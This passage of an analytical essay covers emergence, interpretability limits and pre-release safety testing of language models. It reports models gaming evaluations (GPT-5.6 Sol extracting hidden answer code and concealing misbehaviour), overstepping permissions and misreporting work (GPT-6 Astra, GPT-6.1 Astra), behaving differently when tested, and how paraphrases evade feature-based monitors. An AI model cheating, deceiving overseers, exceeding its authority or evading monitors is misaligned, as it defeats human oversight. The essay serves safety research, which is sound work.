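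A surprise would be harder to dismiss if researchers still couldn't explain the ability once they had the trained model. They can already explain some of the jumps, at least in part. The retrieval task needs a certain number of layers, and induction depends on a mechanism researchers can watch form. Havlík cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If an ability had no such explanation, researchers would still have to find out whether the network was doing something its parts could not account for, or whether they just lacked the tools to understand it.

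## How far interpretability can lead from parts to behaviour

After training, developers have every weight and no longer need to guess from smaller models. But they can tell little about what the model will do from a list of billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers look for a much shorter description that still implies the model's behaviour.

A strongly emergent behaviour would not follow even from a complete description of the model's weights, code and inputs. A weakly emergent one follows from the complete description, but may not follow from anything much shorter. Interpretability researchers look for a shorter description, so they could fail even if nothing about the model is strongly emergent.

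### Describing a small network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer trained to give the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network is small enough to describe completely with a table of its answers to all $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Its 8,320 weights are a much shorter complete description. The researchers also found a description that fits in a sentence: the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the ones it attends to.

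They could make that sentence quite precise. Each time a number goes up by one, the attention it gets relative to the others grows by a factor of about 3.44. With the input 40, 12, 7, 3, practically all the attention goes to the 40. With 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent, and the three 39s share the rest. Anyone who knows the mechanism can therefore predict, without running the network, that inputs of the second kind are among the most likely to go wrong.

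Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism from one network, then measured the same quantities in all 151 networks they had trained from different random seeds. The description held for all of them, but it leaves out their mistakes. The networks answered 99.92 per cent of inputs correctly on average, so someone who relied on the description to predict a network's answers would be wrong on about 13,000 inputs.

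Some behaviour has no description this short. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random phone numbers. The description "it finds the name and gives the stored number" lets us predict that the answer will be a phone number, but not which one. Predicting the digits takes a description about as long as the phone list, because random digits have no pattern. The weights still determine every answer. A language model also stores a great many facts, and predicting its answers would require a list of those facts as well as a short explanation of how it looks them up.

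### When a higher level is enough

*Large Language Models and Emergence* counts a model's ability as emergent only if a few higher-level variables inside the model predict the behaviour so well that the weights and activations (the numbers the network calculates as it runs) add nothing important. Emergence of this kind would help an overseer, who could watch those variables and ignore the rest.

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give an exact test for whether a higher level is self-contained. Let $X$ be the detailed history of a system and $Z$ a summary calculated from it. The summary is informationally closed if

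$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\,Z_{\text{future}}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who knows only the summary's past can predict its future as well as someone who knows every detail.

In a small example, a machine has three internal states, A1, A2 and B, and an observer who can't tell A1 from A2 calls them both A. The table gives the chance of each next state.

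| **Current state** | **Next is A1** | **Next is A2** | **Next is B** |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A1 and A2 behave quite differently, but both lead to B with probability 0.3. Knowing whether the machine is in A1 or A2 would not improve the observer's forecast of the next letter, so the level of A and B is closed. If A2 led to B with probability 0.7 instead, the level would no longer be closed, and the observer would need to know which of the two the machine was in.

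Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, which concerns control rather than prediction. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, explains causal closure with the example of software. A programmer can reliably change what the hardware does by changing the code, without knowing the path of any electron. If the customer-support assistant had a closed level with a variable for "this customer is owed a refund", an overseer could predict and correct its decisions at that level. However, the equivalence guarantees what would happen after an intervention only if the researchers have observed the whole system.

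A closed level is not strongly emergent, because the summary is calculated from the details. It doesn't have to be surprising either. According to the review, it isn't clear how closure relates to novelty, the feature many people have in mind when they call something emergent.

Closure alone also doesn't make a level useful. A summary that always equals 1 is closed, because its present value perfectly predicts its future value, but it gives no information about the system. An overseer needs a closed level that includes the behaviour she is worried about, and such a level may not exist.

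If a system has a higher level of description, that level may be hard to find. Five possible states can be grouped in 52 ways, each a possible summary of the system. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about $5 \times 10^{13}$. Rosas and colleagues narrow the search by first merging histories that lead to the same forecast, but they accept that knowing all the details may not reveal where the higher levels are. They give deep learning as an example of this difficulty, but illustrate the theory itself with models from physics and neuroscience.

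They also distinguish between summaries that work under any starting conditions and those that work only under particular ones. The machine in the table belongs to the first group, since its closure depends only on the chances of moving from one state to another. A language model might have a level that predicts its behaviour well in ordinary conversations but fails on very unusual prompts. Such a level would be a poor basis for oversight, because attackers deliberately use unusual prompts.

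The evidence that language models have such levels is suggestive but incomplete. *Large Language Models and Emergence* discusses a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. If the network used this representation to choose its moves, an observer could predict from the position of the pieces which moves it treats as legal. But another study concluded that the representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics" than to a compact model of the game, and the evidence that it causes the network's choices is weak.

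The paper also quotes Anthropic researchers who traced the mechanisms of a much larger model and found that apparently only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. The paper raises the possibility that a heavily trained model matches the details of its training data one by one and never forms a simpler internal model. In that case, interpretability researchers would be looking for a short description that doesn't exist.

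### The model and its stand-in

A language model is hard to describe neuron by neuron, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the first. A common type, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the numbers at one point in the model using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that a reported feature, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, usually belongs to this second network, not the language model itself.

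The features can't explain what the stand-in fails to reproduce. Researchers can measure this gap by replacing the model's original numbers with the stand-in's output and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as before, and 0 if it predicts as badly as it does with that part switched off. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports such scores for a crosscoder, a stand-in that covers many layers with a single set of features, in a 33-million-parameter model that writes stories. The score averaged more than 0.9 in the first layer and fell to 0.13 in the last.

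That crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better, but size may not solve the whole problem. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted trends to the errors of autoencoders of increasing size and found that some error would remain even in very large ones.

Features also affect one another, which a list of separate features doesn't show. In the ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the most important feature at each neuron preserved just 10 per cent of the recovered performance. In a new crosscoder trained with a penalty for interactions, it preserved 63 per cent, but a stronger penalty made the crosscoder as a whole less accurate. The researchers also report early signs that interactions are significant in sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a certain trigger appears. Someone who inspected such a model one feature at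 a time might miss what sets off the change in behaviour.

This unexplained remainder is a limit of the method, because whatever the features miss is still present in the model's parts. If the researchers replace the stand-in with the original layer, the model works normally again, and that layer consists only of weights and known arithmetic.

A more serious worry for safety is that the stand-in may work on the texts researchers have tried and fail on others. Ladner and Althoff give the example of an auditor who blocks dangerous requests by reading the active features. For one request, the main features concern growing a pathogen, so the auditor blocks it. When the wording changes slightly but the model's weights stay the same, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

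To see how common this is, they tested nine stand-ins for models from five families and compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. When one word was replaced with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 features per layer stayed in the top 20, depending on the stand-in. When a language model rephrased the sentence, only about 5 to 14 stayed, and in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, about two stayed.

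Such a change can come from GPT-2 rather than from an error in the stand-in. GPT-2 predicts a different next token after 21 per cent of the one-word changes, so new features may accurately reflect a change in what the model is doing. To separate the stand-in's errors from changes in the model, Ladner and Althoff used a formal verifier, a program that proves a limit on the stand-in's error for a whole region of inputs, including every combination of synonyms. The proven limit was loosest in GPT-2's later layers. Attacks also produced larger errors there, so the looseness isn't only due to a weakness of the verifier.

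Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier in mind cut the proven limit on its error by about 90 per cent and reduced the number of active features it needed. Even then, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that no paraphrase in the region would dislodge them. They attribute this mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself, which a better autoencoder can't fix.

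### What it takes to prove a model's accuracy

Proofs test an explanation more strictly than examples do. Anyone can prove how accurate the four-number network is by running it on all 16,777,216 inputs, which takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less work. Gross and colleagues therefore measure understanding by how far an explanation shortens the proof without weakening its conclusion much.

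For instance, the mechanism hardly depends on the order of the numbers. One of their proofs uses this to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It then assumes that the numbers come in the least favourable order. Altogether they designed 102 proof strategies, including these:

| **Proof** | **Operations** | **Accuracy it guarantees** |
|---|---|---|
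| Run every input | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the network's actual accuracy. The next proof is sixteen times shorter again, but it guarantees another 25 points less, even though the network's actual accuracy hasn't changed.

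The guarantee falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it doesn't explain. For example, a hundred small components might each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1. But without a proof that they cancel, the guarantee has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and see them as the main obstacle. Their network is also unusually tidy. The pattern that directs its attention to larger numbers is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest in the same part of the network.

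Large models have many layers, and errors can grow from one to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses an inequality that can be written simply as

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer's explanation adds. If $K$ is 2 and each $\delta_l$ is 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.2, a thousand times the error of a single layer. The real error may stay tiny the whole time.

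The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, so nobody has to write one by hand for each model. The resulting guarantees are currently informative only for single layers, and are too weak to rule anything out for a whole model. Verifiers like Ladner and Althoff's also scale poorly, and for now they examine each layer separately.

All this reflects limits in computing power and current methods, since someone could in theory run every input. However, the guarantees in the table concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. The developer of a model that must never help with a biological attack would need a proof about its worst answer.

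### More than one explanation for the same answers

Even a correct explanation may not be the only one. Consider a small network that receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1 and the other is 0. It contains two circuits, or groups of connected neurons:

$$s = \max(0,\,a+b) - 2\max(0,\,a+b-1), \qquad d = \max(0,\,a-b) + \max(0,\,b-a).$$

The network answers "yes" when $s + d$ is more than 0.5.

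| **$a$, $b$** | **$s$** | **$d$** | **Network's answer** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

If a researcher switches off the neurons for $s$, the network still gets the first four rows right, and the researcher may conclude that it works by taking the difference between its inputs. A colleague who switches off $d$ will conclude that it works by adding them. Either circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the first researcher would predict "no" for the last row, where the network outputs "yes".

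A real network can contain several different circuits that implement the same relation between inputs and outputs, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in work cited by *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), this may be the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because the description researchers reach depends on how they do the analysis. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, add that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and propose studying the narrower question of whether two models share the same interpretation.

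No experiment on the first four rows that only tests which circuits are sufficient could show, even in principle, that one explanation is right and the other wrong. This limit applies only to that kind of evidence, since someone who reads all the weights can see both circuits and work out the fifth row exactly. And if two explanations agree on every input an overseer cares about, her forecasts will be the same whichever one she uses.

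### The search for circuits

The two circuits in that example are easy to see because the network has only four hidden neurons. A network with 200 neurons has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ possible subsets, any of which might be the circuit that matters. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether any method could search them quickly.

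Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are off. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input, so, as with the satisfiability problem, no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains hard in shallower networks. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either, under any of the five kinds of approximation they considered.

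Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs makes the problem harder still. Researchers can check a circuit proposed for one input by running it once, but even checking a circuit may be infeasible when it has to work for all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why some circuits look convincing on the examples researchers used to find them and then fail on others.

They also found easier questions. Suppose a researcher switches off neurons one after another until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the last neuron she switched off. This takes at most one run of the model per neuron. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, and it explains only one input, but it gives her a place to intervene. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another is also quick.

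These results describe how much computation the search takes in the worst case. They apply to multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every transformer. Trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They suggest translating some of the hard questions about a single input into satisfiability problems, for which good programs already exist. Chalmers's superbeing could find the smallest circuit by trying every subset, so a failed search is not evidence of strong emergence.

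### Guarantee or microscope

Some researchers still hope that interpretability will provide guarantees. Ladner and Althoff want to follow a whole region of inputs through every layer and prove both that the model is robust and that its features are faithful. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes its procedure as a roadmap for verifying how much of a model's behaviour a crosscoder can explain. For large models, both are still only plans.

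Others describe a more modest role for interpretability. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that Google DeepMind calls its interpretability tools "a microscope". One intended use is to look for discrepancies between a model's written reasoning and its internal state. Such tools can be valuable even if they don't reveal everything, because a single discrepancy is a reason to investigate.

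The article also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment. He wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. This is a reason to develop these techniques, but not evidence that they already work well enough.

The difference between these roles matters most when a tool finds nothing. If a feature for pathogens is active, the auditor has some evidence about the request, but if it is inactive, the request may be harmless or its wording may have activated a different feature. Suppose the feature detects 90 per cent of dangerous requests. Someone who tries 50 wordings, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of evading it, has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A detection rate measured on ordinary requests would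 therefore badly overstate the protection against a determined person.

An explanation is more trustworthy if it predicts results that researchers didn't use to build it. For the four-number network, researchers could list the inputs where the attention is almost evenly split, predict that errors will be more common there, and test the network on them. For a language model, they could write down what a feature implies the model will do with paraphrases they haven't tried, including some chosen by an opponent. A failed prediction would show that the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

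## What tests before release can show

Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will never do, so decisions about release depend mostly on tests. Testers see how a model behaves in thousands of cases and infer how it will behave in billions of others. Philosophers call this induction. How reliable it is depends on how many cases the testers tried and how closely those cases resemble the rest.

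### What 10,000 clean results are worth

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When a series of tests produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, of about three divided by the number of tests. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three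 billion tests without a failure.

The rule doesn't depend on why the model fails, but it does make four assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If testers use 100 prompts and collect 100 answers to each, they have 10,000 results. But if the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they have really run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent.
- The test cases come from the same mix as real use. Suppose one kind of request always makes the model fail and accounts for one test case in 100,000. Then 10,000 tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If one real request in 100 is of this kind, the model will fail 1 per cent of the time, over thirty times the bound.
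- The system is the same in testing and in use. It must have the same weights, instructions and tools, and it must not behave differently because it is being tested.
- The testers recognise a failure when they see one. If they catch 80 per cent of failures, the bound rises only to about 0.04 per cent. If they miss one kind of failure completely, they have no bound on that kind at all.

### Which assumptions each kind of unpredictability threatens

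A configurational law, which applies only to certain arrangements of parts, would not alone make the bound wrong. If the arrangement came up once in every thousand real uses, it would come up about ten times in 10,000 representative tests, and the testers would see what it did. But the tests provide no evidence about arrangements that never came up in them. Running a million small boards of the altered Game of Life would provide no evidence about the solid square. For an AI system, the new arrangement might be a group of 1,200 agents when the testers had tried only one at a time.

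If the system's behaviour is only weakly emergent, clean test results are no better a guide to inputs unlike those the testers tried. But the weights and code determine what the model will do with those inputs, so analysing the network could in principle reveal a failure that no test has triggered. Under a configurational law, that analysis would give the wrong answer, and the developer would have to build the whole arrangement and observe it.

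Undecidability doesn't invalidate the statistical bound. Take the earlier example of a program that answers a number $n$ harmfully only if some other program stops within $n$ steps. Suppose the other program stops after $10^{15}$ steps, and testers and users all choose numbers below a million. The first program will pass every test and never harm a user, so the bound is correct. But no number of passes proves that the program is harmless for every $n$. Tests don't prove an ordinary program harmless either, unless they cover every input. Undecidability means that no general procedure can replace testing by determining whether each program of this kind is harmless.

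An evaluator couldn't tell from test results alone whether a model's bad behaviour came from poor training or from a configurational law. Suppose a model behaves well in conversations of up to 50,000 words and badly in longer ones. Its training data may have contained too few long texts, or a configurational law may apply above a certain length, and the passes and failures would be the same in both cases. An ordinary program could produce any finite list of results by looking up the answers in a table, so no set of results can show that a system did something its program could not. Tests can't reveal undecidability either, because it is a property of an infinite family of questions and each test answers only one. To detect a configurational law, the evaluator would have to recompute the run in small pieces and look for steps where the results differed.

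### The same request, 10,000 times

A language model usually draws its tokens at random, so one answer to a prompt is weak evidence of what other answers it might give. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it always took the most likely token. When it drew tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

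Another model judged the answers, and with so many answers even a very accurate judge will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would get at least one false flag. But if the judge errs about equally often on every model, Olmo's result implies that false flags account for at most 17.9 percentage points of Llama's 74-point rise.

### Extending the trend among the worst cases

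These small probabilities can help forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They then look for a trend among the worst prompts. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They assume that

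$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, and fit the positive constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten worst prompts in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a success rate of at least one in a million attempts, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least one in 10,000. As $n$ rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the logarithm shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 in powers of ten. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

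Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly forecast the probability that a model would give one specified harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

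Across all the sizes tested, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. Most of those misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

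The method lets testers use fewer prompts, but it still assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Making rare failures common

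Testers can also make failures more frequent on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues apply it to language models as follows:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes harmful answers more likely.
2. Collect answers from the unsafe version.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
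4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives them once in five. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. Testers who collected 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

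The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the original model's harmful answers are half malware and half fraud, but the unsafe version almost never writes about fraud, most samples will contain only malware and the estimate will be about half the true rate. When fraud does appear, its weight will be very large and the estimate will rise sharply. Testers can therefore see many failures and still miss an important kind.

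Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a second one. They regularly refocus on partly written answers that seem likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal numbers. For example, if a harmful answer has to pass six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, its overall chance is one in a million. Testers who make extra copies of the answers that survive each stage only have to estimate six one-in-ten chances. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

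### Estimating a failure without finding one

All these methods need examples of the failure, or at least of answers on the way to it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a probability can be easy to estimate even when examples are impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of one in $2^{256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

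Wu and Hilton looked for a similar shortcut in three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the model's most likely output. They used tokens whose true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. One method split the network's final vector from each run into two parts, then combined the parts from different runs in every possible way. This produced about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, enough to include some that would produce even a very rare token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

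Wu and Hilton got better results by searching for inputs that produced the token. But they had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found nothing and so estimated zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method moves in stages through the network's internal vectors towards those that produce the token. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

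The best method depended on how much each kind of error mattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on two of the models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it usually overestimated. A developer deciding whether a model could cause a disaster might reasonably prefer that bias.

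These experiments are very different from real safety evaluations. They used tiny models and looked at single-token outputs, which a developer could just block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long texts or a series of actions.

### Replaying real conversations

Tests designed to provoke failures don't show how often ordinary users will encounter them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an alternative they developed at OpenAI. They take recent conversations with an existing model, remove the last reply from each and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then counts the misbehaviour in the new replies, and they use this count as a forecast. After the release, they repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

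In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and applied the method to earlier releases in hindsight. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all these forecasts. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

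Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. But the replays gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to their simulation, which did not exactly reproduce the real system and its tools. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is some evidence that the mix of requests in ordinary chat changes little from one release to the next, as the rule of three requires. But the main study excluded business customers and coding agents, and a model with new abilities may attract new kinds of requests.

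Replaying conversations can't replace tests for very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a million replays.

### When the model knows it is being tested

Models can easily recognise many tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real use. The model labelled almost all conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replays.

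A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. But if it does, running more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. Suppose that a safe model passes every test, and so does an unsafe model that behaves well whenever it recognises one. Their results would be identical, so the developer couldn't use them to tell which model it has, however many tests it ran. The replays reduce this problem, because GPT-5.2 could hardly tell them from real conversations.

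Cheating can also make test results hard to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cases:

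| **How METR counts cheating** | **Estimated time horizon** | **95 per cent confidence interval** |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and it may well be right, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on its own measurement.

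METR also found it somewhat reassuring that people had noticed the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. To find out whether it had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional tests before release do not provide. It would help them to know whether the developer had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR credits OpenAI for not training against that reasoning.

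### A failed test and a cancelled release

Testers need fewer assumptions to draw a conclusion from a failure than from a clean result. If a model exceeds its instructions even once, they know that it can, whatever mix of cases they used. But they may misjudge how often it would do so in real use, because a model might exceed its instructions more often when the situation appears to have no real consequences.

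The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but went ahead because it believed the action was harmless. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced this behaviour, and that OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the released product would complete such an attack, but it is good evidence that the model did not reliably follow its rules.

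OpenAI's own tests led it to cancel the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to slacken on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users.

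The tests were useful here because they revealed a problem while OpenAI could still keep the model from the public. OpenAI didn't need an exact failure rate or a theory of why the model overstepped. But these faults were common enough to show up in testing, so the case provides little evidence of how well tests detect rare ones. And because OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in public use.

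## Oversight of systems that cannot be fully predicted

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without knowing what the model would have done in public. Oversight often works without such predictions, because people can detect, limit or undo actions they did not foresee. Still, each source of unpredictability reduces their ability to do so in some way.

| **Source of unpredictability** | **What overseers can no longer rely on** | **What still works** |
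|---|---|---|
| A new law that applies only to certain arrangements | Calculating from the weights and code what a new arrangement will do | Enlarging the system in steps, enforcing limits on separate machines, and using the law in forecasts once someone has found it |
| No shortcut to the outcome | Knowing an exact output without running the system | Running a copy first and holding back its output, or proving something about all outputs together |
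| Undecidability | One procedure that gives the right verdict on every program | Rejecting doubtful programs and stopping the others after a fixed time |
| Abilities that nobody forecast | Knowing before training what a model will be able to do | Testing during training, adding safeguards early, and widening access gradually |
| Unknown inputs | Assuming that real use will resemble the tests | Permissions that apply whatever the input, and monitoring of real use |

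A configurational law would damage oversight the most, because developers could not rely on even a correct proof about the program to predict what the machine would do. They might also get no warning if they enlarged the system in steps. On the altered Game of Life board, squares of 98 and 99 cells a side behave normally, and only the square of 100 stands still. But if developers add agents a few at a time and restrict what the group can reach, the first surprise should do less harm. The restrictions should run on separate, ordinary machines. A law about the large system would probably not affect these machines, because it would have to apply to the system and its restrictions together.

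Even when the only way to learn a model's output is to run it, a developer can still test a single answer in advance on a copy of the model, though testing the work of agents this way is much harder. Undecidability is the easiest problem to manage because a company can decline to run programs it doesn't understand, even though a regulator cannot successfully judge every possible program.

Abilities that nobody predicted are a problem mainly for irreversible decisions. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it if a user discovers something alarming, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. Unknown inputs matter less when limits apply to the actions a system can take. For example, a payment server that blocks transfers above a set amount will block them regardless of what the customer wrote to the assistant.

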